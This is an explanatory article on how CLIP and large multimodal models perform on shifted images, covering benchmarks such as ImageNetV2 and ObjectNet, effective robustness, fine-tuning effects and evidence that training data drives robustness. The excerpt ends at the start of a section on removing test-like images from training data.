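# How large multimodal models perform on shifted images: the evidence on scale, instruction tuning and language priors

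## What is a multimodal model, and when is an image out of distribution?

A large multimodal model is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in free text. Examples include OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen-VL series. A user can give one a photograph of a bird and ask for the species, or a chart and ask which year had the highest sales. Developers train these models on images and text gathered mostly from the web, far more than anyone could look through, and test them on standard sets of questions. In use, the models also receive other kinds of images, such as children's drawings, night-time frames from wildlife cameras and close-ups of skin lesions. A distribution shift is a difference like this between the data a model was trained on (or is usually tested on) and the data it is given now.

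Two developments raised the hope that such models would cope with shift. The models grew in parameters and training data, and developers began to tune them to follow instructions about images. Whether either development helps is an empirical question, but "helps" can mean three things that are easily confused. A model may score higher on changed images because it is better at everything. It may lose less accuracy than its predecessors when the images change. Or it may do better on changed images than its ordinary accuracy would predict. Results can support one of these claims without supporting the others. A language model can also often guess the answer from the question, in which case a good score is little evidence of how it handles images of any kind.

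### Contrastive models and large multimodal models

The older design is the contrastive model, which scores how well an image matches a caption and generates no text. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has two networks, one that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and one that does the same for text. OpenAI trained CLIP on batches of captioned web images. Each training update pushes an image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch. To classify an image with the trained model, a researcher writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a cat", and picks the class whose caption scores highest. Such a test is zero-shot, meaning that the model has not been trained on the task's own labelled examples.

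Large multimodal models usually contain the vision encoder from a contrastive model, which is half of that model. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes the current generation as joining a vision encoder, often from CLIP or a successor, to a large language model through a connector. The vision encoder is a network that divides an image into small squares, called patches, and turns them into vectors. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on these models, describes how the encoder then refines each patch's vector using all the others, so that it carries both local detail and some information about the whole scene. The connector is a much smaller network that converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for its tokens, which are words and pieces of words.

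ZAYA1-VL-8B, a 9.2-billion-parameter model from the company Zyphra, divides an image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and its connector merges every two-by-two block of patches into one vector. An image of 448 by 448 pixels therefore yields 1,024 patches and 256 vectors. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how the similar Qwen2.5-VL models then place such vectors in the language model's input, like the embedding of any other token. Flamingo, an early model from DeepMind, instead let the text draw on the image through extra attention layers, and BLIP-2 used a set of learned queries to extract the information the language model needed. The plain projection that the open model LLaVA introduced has since become the common choice of connector.

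The language model produces its answer one token at a time. Write v for the image vectors, x for the question and y₁, y₂, y₃ for the successive tokens of the answer. The probability of the whole answer is then

P(y | v, x) = P(y₁ | v, x) × P(y₂ | v, x, y₁) × P(y₃ | v, x, y₁, y₂) × …

Without v, the formula describes an ordinary language model. The probability that a model gives an answer from the text alone is called its language prior, and the formula does not guarantee that adding v changes this probability by much. Asked for the colour of a banana, a model with a sensible prior will answer "yellow" with or without a picture, which is correct for a yellow banana but wrong for a green one.

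### How the models are trained

Image-text pretraining comes first, and the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives unusually full figures for it. The team took an existing contrastive encoder, SigLIP 2, and trained it further on images of varying resolution. They then trained only the connector between the encoder and the language model, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images, visual knowledge and pictures of text. After that, they trained every parameter on roughly 2.1 trillion more tokens of web documents, questions about images, science exercises, video and plain text.

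The next stage is visual instruction tuning, which trains the model on images paired with questions or instructions and the desired answers. This turns a model that continues documents into one that does what a user asks. The Qwen Team used about 1.2 million examples, a third of which had no image. Before the last stage, they also trained the models to imitate stronger ones, using only text.

That last stage is reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, a program or a second model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A rule can check answers to mathematics problems or object-location tasks, but the Qwen Team used other language models to judge answers to open-ended requests. The team also used this stage to correct strong but wrong prior beliefs that, by its account, supervised tuning had left in the model. It chose tasks that would trigger the resulting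 errors, such as counting objects that appear in unexpected numbers and telling the time from difficult clocks.

The later stages are small. *LoopVL* (2026), a model trained in the same order, used 16.81 billion tokens for supervised tuning and 0.006 billion for visual reinforcement learning, about 2,800 times fewer. A stage that small probably doesn't teach a model much about new kinds of images. It is more likely to change how the model uses what it learned in pretraining, but this is inferred from the token counts and needs testing.

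Some developers no longer add vision to a finished language model. In native multimodal pretraining, as *More Than Seeing* (2026) defines it, they train a single model from scratch on image patches interleaved with text, and compute the training error on the text tokens only. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), by researchers at Meta and Oxford, lists Gemini and Llama 4 among the models that introduce vision early, and Qwen3-VL among those that add it late. In its controlled experiments on models of about 2.3 billion parameters, adding vision late meant that training changed the visual components less and the models relied more on their language priors. Many of the experiments on shifted images used older models that added vision late. If the same holds at commercial scale, their findings will not fully apply to newer models that introduce it early.

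### What changes when the images change

Let X be the image and Y its correct label. In a covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(X), changes, but P(Y | X), the label that goes with a given image, stays the same. For example, the pixels of a pencil sketch of a banana are very different from those of the photographs in a fruit dataset, but the correct label is still "banana". In a semantic shift, the labels themselves are new. If a classifier that has learned only cats, dogs and horses is shown an okapi, none of the labels it can give is correct. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines this condition strictly, requiring that the training and test labels have none in common.

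Semantic shift is a natural concern for a classifier with a fixed list of classes. The concept fits a large multimodal model badly, because the model can produce any word and its web training data probably included most nouns. Experiments on these models therefore mostly concern covariate shift. The text can shift as well as the image, as when a familiar photograph comes with an oddly worded question. *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (Oh, Fang et al., 2025) derived a bound that ties the difference between familiar and shifted data to discrepancies in both the images and the texts, and tested it on 61 shift scenarios.

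To study a shift, researchers need a reference test, which is the standard test set, and a shifted test, which poses the same task with changed images. For everyday objects, the reference is usually ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers used for a decade to train and compare image classifiers. The shifted tests fall into a few groups.

Some tests use new photographs collected by the original procedure, as in ImageNetV2. Others keep the objects but change the medium to drawings and other renditions; the common ones are ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R, PACS and DomainNet. ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects in unusual poses and settings, such as lying on their sides or in the wrong room. Corruption tests such as ImageNet-C add noise, blur, simulated weather or compression artefacts to existing photographs, each at five strengths. Tests of new places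 or cameras include iWildCam and TerraIncognita, which show the same animals from camera traps in different locations, and FMoW, which makes a similar change with satellite images. Specialised tests use images of tissue slides, chest X-rays, skin lesions and drawings of molecules. The task usually changes along with these images, so there is no true reference test.

Shifts in background or location expose spurious correlations, which are links between a label and an irrelevant feature that hold in training and fail elsewhere. If nearly every cow in the training data stands on grass, grass is good evidence for "cow", and an ordinary-looking cow on a beach becomes hard to recognize.

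Corruptions, unlike the other shifts, are synthetic: researchers make them by altering existing images. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) reserved the term "natural" for shifts among unmodified images. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts predicted robustness to natural ones weakly at best. The models were all image classifiers from 2020 or earlier, but the warning against treating one family of shifts as a proxy for another still applies.

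### Out of which distribution?

An image is out of distribution for a model when it comes from a distribution that the training data did not cover. For a model trained only on ImageNet, blurring a photograph was enough, because the training photographs were clean. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is not true of web-trained models, since the web is full of blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures. A high score on ImageNet-C may show that a model generalises well, or only that its training data contained many blurred images.

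In principle, one could check whether an image is out of distribution by searching the model's training data. But the leading models' data are secret, and the developers of many other models publish only the weights. Even with an open dataset of several billion images, somebody would have to decide how similar a training image must be before it counts as coverage. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran 15 models on 20 datasets from most of the families above in *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Large Multimodal Models*, and they could not settle the question either. They wrote that where the models did well on drawings and paintings of common objects, those domains may have been in the training data.

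Researchers therefore use proxies, such as similarity to a public web dataset. The usual choice is LAION, a family of captioned web image collections, the largest of which has more than five billion pairs. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, an earlier release with 400 million pairs, for pictures resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions and found them easily. They also computed the Fréchet inception distance, which uses an encoder to turn two image collections into vectors and measures how much the statistics of those vectors differ. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their own test, LAION-C. These distances rank the tests but don't give a threshold beyond which an image is out of distribution, and they depend on the encoder (here a CLIP model). LAION is also not the training set of GPT-4o or Gemini, though web collections of this size probably contain similar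 kinds of images.

Measured difficulty is another stand-in. Li and colleagues reason that if models solve a test almost perfectly, either they generalise extremely well or the test was never out of distribution, and that if the same models do far worse on a second test, the second is probably further from their training data. Lin and colleagues build their benchmark on this idea. They use contrastive models to score how strongly an image supports each object label, and set aside the poorly supported cases. They call a case hard if the models agree on it and simple if they do not. After people check the selection, the benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, many about small or incidental objects in ordinary scenes.

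Difficulty seems the weakest stand-in for unfamiliarity, because a familiar object can be hard to spot, such as a half-hidden bicycle at the edge of a street photograph. Lin and colleagues answer that such objects receive little emphasis in training, and they report further checks against the training corpora of open models. Still, models will do badly on a test set chosen because models fail on it. ImageNet-A, for example, contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than the ResNet-50 scored near chance on it, while stronger ones improved steeply, a pattern that the unfiltered tests do not show.

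The remaining approach is to invent distortions so odd that the web is unlikely to contain them. LAION-C has six, including one that rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of small unrelated photographs with matching colours, one that slices it into bent vertical lines, and one that alternates the brightness of its squares like a chessboard. The argument for novelty is much stronger here than with the other stand-ins, but the images are artificial. Hardly anyone will need a model to recognise a dog made of tiny photographs, and the finding of Taori and colleagues about synthetic shifts gives some reason to doubt that success on such images would transfer. At their greatest strengths, the distortions also destroy information. Li and colleagues set the top level so that either people or a standard vision model would have to guess, so failure at that level is not a sign of poor generalisation.

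"Shifted" is for these reasons a safer word than "out of distribution". It asserts a difference from the reference test, which anyone can inspect.

### The robustness gap and effective robustness

The simplest measure of what a shift costs is the robustness gap:

robustness gap = accuracy on the reference test − accuracy on the shifted test

The difference in accuracy between two tests is meaningful only if the tests are otherwise comparable. ObjectNet shares 113 classes with ImageNet, so Taori and colleagues computed reference accuracy on those classes alone. They also used only natural test sets with human-reviewed labels, because wrong labels would also produce a gap. People do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, which suggests that harder images don't fully explain the gap in models' accuracy between the two.

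A smaller gap need not mean a more robust model, however. Across large groups of models, accuracy on the shifted test rises with accuracy on the reference test in a regular way, so some improvement under shift comes free with any general improvement. Effective robustness removes that part:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − β(accuracy on the reference test)

Here β is a line fitted to baseline models, which had no special treatment to make them robust. It predicts an ordinary model's shifted accuracy from its reference accuracy. Suppose model A scores 70 on the reference test and 50 on the shifted test, model B scores 85 and 70, and the baseline line passes through both points. A third model, C, scores 60 and 45.

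| Model | Reference | Shifted | Gap | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| B | 85 | 70 | 15 | 70 | 0 |
| C | 60 | 45 | 15 | 36.7 | +8.3 |

Model B is 20 points more accurate than A on shifted images, and its gap is 15 points compared with A's 20. Both have zero effective robustness because their shifted accuracy is exactly what their reference accuracy predicts. C has the same gap as B and is the only model in the table with positive effective robustness, but it is the least accurate of the three on shifted images. B is the best choice for use because it is the most accurate on those images.

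Taori and colleagues found cases like C when they tested classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to mislead a classifier. On a test of small changes between video frames, these classifiers had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But among the ResNet-50 models, this training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by 8.5 points on average. They therefore ask that any intervention both lift a model above the line and raise its shifted accuracy.

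The table uses a straight line fitted to raw percentages, which is a simplification because such a line can predict impossible accuracies. For example, it would give a model with a reference accuracy of 30 a shifted accuracy of −3.3. Researchers therefore fit the line after a logit transformation, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100, and then convert the predictions back to percentages. A line fitted this way through the same two points predicts 39.6 for C, so C's effective robustness is 5.4, which is still positive but a third smaller than in the table. Small differences in effective robustness can thus depend on how the line was fitted, and also on which baseline models were used to fit it.

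They can depend even more on the reference test. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs from Flickr, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the reference, and the ImageNet models looked more robust when the reference was a test set drawn from YFCC. This happens because a model does relatively poorly on a reference test that does not match its training data, so the line predicts low accuracy on the shifted test and the model exceeds that prediction. Shi and colleagues propose using a reference test for each training set and fitting a plane instead of a line. This requires knowing what the models were trained on, which nobody outside the companies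 knows for GPT-4o or Gemini. A claim that such a model has high effective robustness relative to ImageNet is therefore open to the same objection.

### Turning free text into a score

All these measures are calculated from accuracy, which is harder to determine when a model answers in free text. A contrastive model always picks from the captions it receives. A large multimodal model shown a photograph of a dog may reply "a golden retriever puppy", "retriever" or "man's best friend", and someone must decide which replies count as correct. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, distinguish three formats.

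In the multiple-choice format, the prompt offers a few class names, four in Kisel and colleagues' experiments, and one is correct. Random wrong options are easy to reject, so the task is harder when the wrong options are classes that classifiers often confuse with the correct one. In the closed-list format, the prompt contains every class in the dataset, all 1,000 for ImageNet, and the model must choose one. Models sometimes answer with a name that is not on the list. Earlier studies marked those replies wrong, whereas Kisel and colleagues also tried replacing each with the listed name closest in meaning. In the open format, the prompt contains no list, only a few sample answers to show how specific the reply should be. A text encoder then turns the reply into a vector, and the class name with the nearest vector becomes the prediction.

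The formats measure different things, and the choice can shift a model's accuracy substantially. Guessing scores 25 per cent with four options, 50 per cent on the yes-or-no questions of Lin and colleagues, and 0.1 per cent on the full ImageNet list, so a gap measured in one format cannot be compared with a gap measured in another. A model can also score badly because its replies are in the wrong format, even if it recognises the image. In the results of Zhang and colleagues, the small model Kosmos-2 scored exactly zero on four molecular tests with two classes each. To choose the wrong class every time, it would have to tell the classes apart perfectly, so it is far more likely that its replies matched neither class name.

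## Why did training on web images make models more robust?

### A second ImageNet test set

By 2019, researchers had spent most of a decade comparing image classifiers on one ImageNet test set. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested how much of this progress carried over to new photographs. The researchers built a second test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could.

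Recht and colleagues searched Flickr, the photo-sharing site that supplied much of ImageNet, for pictures uploaded around the same time as ImageNet's. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, viewed the candidates in grids of 48 and selected those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also included images from the old test set, so the researchers could measure their selection frequencies too. For each class they drew ten new images with matching selection frequencies, then removed mislabelled ones by hand. The final set had 10,000 photographs.

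Every model did worse on the new test, typically by 11 to 14 points. PNASNet, the best model on the old test, fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent, and AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5 to 44.0. But the ranking barely changed. AlexNet came 64th on both tests, and PNASNet slipped from first to third. A model's new score was close to 1.11 times its old score, minus 20.2 points.

The slope of 1.11 is evidence against the suspicion that researchers had tuned their models to the quirks of the old test. Later models had been tuned more, so if the suspicion were right, they would have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, but they gained slightly more. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the test might still have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which this comparison could not detect.

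They thought it more likely that the new images were slightly harder for the classifiers of the time (not necessarily for people), and they drew two more test sets from the same pool of candidates to see how much this could matter. In the original ImageNetV2, the average selection frequency was 0.73, and accuracy fell by an average of 11.8 points. Accuracy fell by only 3.2 points on a set with an average frequency of 0.85, and rose by 2.1 on a set of the ten most frequently selected images per class, where the average was 0.93. All three sets contain correctly labelled Flickr photographs of the same 1,000 classes, yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between the hardest and the easiest. That is about the same as the gap on the old test between the best and worst convolutional networks newer than AlexNet.

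### Why most models fall on one line

Recht and colleagues also gave a simple model of how such a regular relationship could arise, though they did not offer it as the true explanation. Give each classifier a skill s and each image a difficulty τ, and let the probability of a correct answer be Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy on the whole set is

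accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Applying the inverse of Φ to both sides leaves (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1), which is a linear function of skill, s. A second test set has its own μ and σ, but its transformed accuracy is also linear in s. Transformed accuracy on one test is therefore a linear function of transformed accuracy on the other. The published scores fit this fairly well. On the transformed scale, PNASNet lost 0.36 units, AlexNet lost 0.31, and a method that predates deep learning, with a starting accuracy of 35.1 per cent, lost 0.32.

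In this model, a single number determines a classifier's accuracy on every test, so all classifiers fall on the line. A real classifier that falls off the line must have some ability that matters more on the shifted images than on the reference images.

Taori and colleagues looked for such classifiers in 2020. They fitted the line to 78 models trained on ImageNet in the standard way. Reference accuracy accounted for nearly all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 and 95 per cent of the variation on ObjectNet. Most of another 86 models, which had been given treatments meant to make them robust, such as training on distorted images, also stayed on the line on these new photographs. Such treatments helped more on drawings and other renditions. One combination of image distortions gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R.

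The main exceptions on new photographs were models trained on far more than ImageNet's 1.2 million training images. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 was 2.1 points above the line, and several pretrained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above it. NoisyStudent, which used 300 million images from a private Google collection, was 1.1 points above it. But a ResNet-101 that used the same Google collection was 0.23 points below the line, so more data alone didn't guarantee more robustness.

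To test the effect of dataset size separately, Taori and colleagues trained models on fractions of ImageNet, down to one image in 32, and on subsets with 500, 250 or 125 classes. Models trained on these smaller sets were less accurate but fell on the same line for ImageNetV2. More photographs of the same kind therefore raised accuracy on both test sets but did not lift a model above the line.

### CLIP against a classifier of equal accuracy

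CLIP was the first model to score far above the line on several of these tests at once. In 2021 OpenAI compared its best CLIP model, used zero-shot, with ResNet-101, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels. Both scored 76.2 per cent on ImageNet.

| Test | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (reference) | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | +35.0 |
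| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | +51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | +74.4 |

CLIP was more accurate than the ResNet on every shifted test, and it lost less accuracy. On ImageNetV2, its robustness gap was 6.1 points, compared with 11.9 for the ResNet. CLIP also had higher effective robustness, because the two models had the same reference accuracy and so that could not explain its lead.

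Some of the differences are less impressive than they look. ImageNet-A consists of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so the 2.7 per cent scored by the closely related ResNet-101 is partly a result of how the test was built. CLIP's ObjectNet score depends on using that dataset's own names for the objects; with ImageNet's names, it scored about 70 per cent. ImageNet-R has only 200 classes, so CLIP's 88.9 per cent there does not mean that it classifies drawings more accurately than photographs. CLIP's lead is smallest on ImageNetV2, whose images are most like those in the reference test.

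Matching the models on ImageNet accuracy rules out the explanation that CLIP is simply a better classifier overall, but it controls for nothing else. CLIP learned from 400 million images and the ResNet from 1.28 million. CLIP also had captions instead of class labels, a contrastive loss instead of a classification loss, and a newer architecture. Unlike the ResNet, it had not trained on ImageNet's own examples, and Shi and colleagues later showed that using ImageNet as the reference test overstates the robustness of models trained on other data.

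*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) compared CLIP models with standard ImageNet models on a wider set of tests, and CLIP was generally no more robust, except on the natural shifts.

### What fine-tuning did to the advantage

In *CLIP*, its announcement of the model, OpenAI conjectured that earlier classifiers had in effect cheated by training on ImageNet and learning whatever worked there, like a student who revises only from past papers. A zero-shot model isn't trained on ImageNet, so it can't cheat in this way.

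OpenAI tested the conjecture by adapting CLIP to ImageNet. It kept the vision encoder fixed and used ImageNet's labelled images to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the encoder's outputs as its input. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4 per cent, about three years' worth of progress at the time, but average accuracy on seven shifted tests fell slightly. The probe gained 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, but it lost 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on sketches, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R. Effective robustness declined gradually as the probe was trained on more examples. A probe trained on 16 examples per class matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was already less accurate on the shifted tests.

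In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) retrained the encoder as well. They fine-tuned every weight of the same CLIP model, which means they continued training the finished model on labelled examples from a particular task.

| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | Average of five shifted tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Linear probe | 85.2 | 72.6 |
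| All weights fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Average of zero-shot and fine-tuned weights | 86.8 | 76.9 |

Full fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy by one point more than the probe did, but lowered accuracy on the shifted tests by four points. Accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from 77.7 to 65.4 per cent. ImageNet accuracy shows little of such damage. Wortsman and colleagues tried two learning rates, which set the size of each training update, with a smaller CLIP model. The resulting models differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points on the shifted tests.

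The last row of the table comes from a simple remedy, which is to average each weight of the zero-shot model with the corresponding weight of the fine-tuned model. The averaged model beat both models on ImageNet and on the average of the shifted tests. Its weights also came partly from training on ImageNet, so the cheating conjecture cannot be right in its simplest form. How far fine-tuning moves the weights from their pretrained values probably matters more than whether the model has been trained on ImageNet. Averaging also improved on the fine-tuned model by 3.5 points on satellite images and 6.2 points on wildlife photographs. But zero-shot CLIP scored below 30 per cent on both of those tests, so its robustness on everyday objects had not made it accurate on specialised images.

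Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) tracked this loss of robustness during fine-tuning in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*. Partway through, models pretrained on larger datasets were more robust than their ImageNet accuracy predicted, but by the end this advantage had disappeared. This probably explains why models trained on extra data showed so little added robustness in 2020. Developers usually fine-tuned such models on ImageNet before releasing them, so Taori and colleagues would have measured them after most of the benefit had gone. Fine-tuning may not remove all of it, however. According to *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet were less robust than before but still clearly more robust than ordinary classifiers.

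Full fine-tuning is also sometimes more robust than linear probing. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven fine-tuning methods and six training domains. Full fine-tuning had the highest out-of-distribution robustness, at 73 per cent, and linear probing the lowest, at 61 per cent. Robustness also varied with the training images. Models fine-tuned on the "real" domain, the one closest to the pretraining data, reached 64 per cent, against 73 per cent for those fine-tuned on infographics. The damage that Wortsman and colleagues measured may therefore be partly due to their use of ImageNet, a large set of photographs that resembles much of CLIP's pretraining data.

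### Five candidate causes

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible sources of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, training with captions, the contrastive loss, the prompts used at test time, and the training distribution (the kinds of images in the training set). OpenAI had already reported that the architecture and size of its CLIP models did not affect their robustness.

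Fang and colleagues dismissed training set size as an explanation for the robustness without running a new experiment. They relied on the earlier finding that training on random subsets of ImageNet leaves effective robustness unchanged. That evidence stops at about a million images, and CLIP was trained on 400 million, so this is the weakest part of their argument.

**Captions.** To test these, they needed a set of images with both captions and class labels. None was suitable, so they traced ImageNet's pictures back to Flickr and recovered the photographers' titles, descriptions and tags, such as the title "A Phone Call at Night" for a picture of a payphone. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, covers 463,622 of ImageNet's training images. The class name appears in the text for 94 per cent of them, often among many other words.

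They trained the same ResNet-50 vision encoder in two ways, with CLIP's method on the captions and as an ordinary classifier on the labels. The caption-trained model scored 31.5 per cent on ImageNet and the label-trained one 48.7. Comparing the two models' shifted accuracies directly would confuse robustness with general accuracy, so they also trained both kinds of model on smaller portions of the data. Label-trained models with 30 and 40 per cent of the images scored 29.3 and 33.8 on ImageNet, on either side of the caption-trained model. On ImageNet-R these two scored 10.8 and 13.0, and the caption-trained model 10.9. On ImageNetV2 they scored 23.1 and 27.6, and the caption-trained model 24.0. The caption-trained model did somewhat better on ObjectNet (9.1, against 6.0 and 7.9) and somewhat worse on sketches (2.7, against 3.6 and 4.7). These differences are all much smaller than the leads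 of 35 points and more in OpenAI's comparison.

Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment with OpenAI's trained text encoder, which had learned from all 400 million captions, in case half a million were too few to teach the encoder much. Accuracy on ImageNet rose to 38.3 per cent, but effective robustness did not improve.

The reverse experiment kept the web images and removed most of the language. CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a subset of YFCC with nearly 15 million photographs, are more robust than ImageNet models. Fang and colleagues took an encoder trained on the images alone with SimCLR, which pulls together the vectors of two altered copies of the same picture. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names and kept the 1.7 million images whose caption matched exactly one class. Finally, they discarded the captions and trained an ordinary classifier on the resulting labels.

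This classifier scored 35.7 per cent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 on the shifted tests. A CLIP model with the same vision architecture and all the captions scored 37.9 and 19.9, so the classifier was only 2.2 and 1.1 points behind despite having no model of language. The label-trained model that used 60 per cent of ImageNet-Captions had a higher ImageNet accuracy than either, at 41.2, but averaged only 17.0 on the shifted tests, even leaving out ImageNet-A, on which it did very badly. That comparison is rough because the architectures differ, but it agrees with the lines that Fang and colleagues fitted. Language still played some part in the experiment, because the first classifier's labels came from captions.

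The remaining two candidates are the prompts and the contrastive loss. In more than a hundred runs with a trained CLIP model, Fang and colleagues varied the class names and the wording around them, sometimes surrounding the names with random words. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by making the model much worse on ImageNet. Mixing its answers with random guesses would have had the same effect. As for the contrastive loss, models trained on ImageNet's images with SimCLR and similar methods had little or no effective robustness.

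Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution almost entirely determines CLIP's robustness. On their account, captions help indirectly, by allowing the model to train on 400 million varied images that nobody could have sorted into consistent classes.

### From small training runs to large ones

The models in these experiments were poor classifiers. The best caption-trained model on YFCC scored 37.9 per cent on ImageNet, half of what OpenAI's CLIP achieved, and was trained on less than a twentieth as many images. Applying these results to CLIP assumes that the same linear trends hold at much higher accuracy.

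Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, avoided part of this difficulty by cutting ImageNet to 100 classes, on which even a small training set yields an accurate model. They assembled a dataset, JANuS, from ImageNet, LAION, YFCC and another set of labelled web photographs. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on class labels and averaged their accuracy over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

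| Training images | Approximate number | Reference accuracy | Average shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 120,000 | 87.0 | 42.4 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 1.2 million | 95.6 | 50.5 |
| JANuS | 1.2 million | 90.8 | 65.5 |
| JANuS with more of YFCC | 2.4 million | 92.7 | 70.2 |
| ImageNet, about 21,000 classes | 12 million | 93.9 | 53.8 |

When both training sets had 1.2 million images, replacing ImageNet with the mixture lowered reference accuracy by 4.8 points and raised shifted accuracy by 15. Using ten times as many ImageNet images raised shifted accuracy by 3.3 points. The kind of image therefore matters far more than the number, even in accurate models trained without captions. This is good support for Fang and colleagues where their own evidence was weakest.

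Feuer and colleagues report that a classifier trained on 2.4 million images was about as robust as a CLIP model with the same type of vision encoder trained on 400 million. The comparison exaggerates how much less data the classifier needed, because they chose the 2.4 million images to show the 100 classes in the test, while OpenAI's collection had to cover far more than those classes. They also trained models on captions for the same images, and with about half a million images or more, these were less robust than the models trained on labels.

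They conclude that architecture matters more than the earlier work suggested. VOLO, a recent transformer, scored 55 per cent on sketches, while VGG-16, a network from 2014, scored 25 per cent, though both were trained only on ImageNet. They attribute only part of that difference to VOLO's higher accuracy in general, and several newer designs do not fit the line that Taori and colleagues drew. "Almost entirely" therefore seems too strong. The training distribution is the largest influence anyone had isolated by 2023, but architecture also has some influence of its own.

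The evidence on larger training sets comes from comparing models that had already been trained. *Interpreting CLIP* covers models trained on six web collections, the largest with about two billion images. All of these models were robust to the ImageNet shifts, but those trained on ImageNet-Captions were not. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) sorts errors by visual factors such as an object's shape or pattern. On each factor, models trained on 80 million, 400 million and two billion LAION images followed one trend, and models trained on OpenAI's data followed another. This is what we would expect if robustness depends on the source of the images rather than their number. It fills much of the gap left by Fang and colleagues, who ruled out size using subsets of ImageNet.

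The finding about captions has no comparable support at full scale. Feuer and colleagues surveyed more than 650 published models and saw no reliable advantage for captions on the full ImageNet task below 400 million images. They saw hints of an advantage above that number, but they had few models to compare, and the caption-trained ones also used a different architecture, so the cause of the difference was unclear. They cite an earlier experiment by Santurkar and others, in which training with captions made models more robust than training on images alone, provided that the dataset was large and the captions were descriptive and consistent. Flickr titles are neither descriptive nor consistent, and developers now train on much cleaner captions, many of them written by other models, so a test that used photographers' titles may understate what such captions contribute.

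"Training distribution" is also a broad answer, because it doesn't say which property of web images makes models more robust. Fang and colleagues say it is diversity. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) compared CLIP models trained on six sources and found no source that was best on every test, as the most varied one should have been if general variety were all that mattered. Images from the stock-photo agency Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while images from the forum site Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) suggests a simpler reason for CLIP's success with drawings, which is that its training data contained similar images. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, the effective robustness of a model trained only on LAION's natural images was much closer to an ImageNet classifier's than that of a model trained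 on LAION's renditions.

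## Are the established shifted test sets still unfamiliar to web-trained models?

If CLIP does well on drawings because it trained on drawings, then ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R no longer test how well it handles unfamiliar images. Researchers built both for classifiers trained almost entirely on photographs. A web-trained model could score highly on them and still be no better than earlier models on a new kind of image. One way to check is to remove the drawings from the training data and retrain the model.

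### Removing the images most like the test

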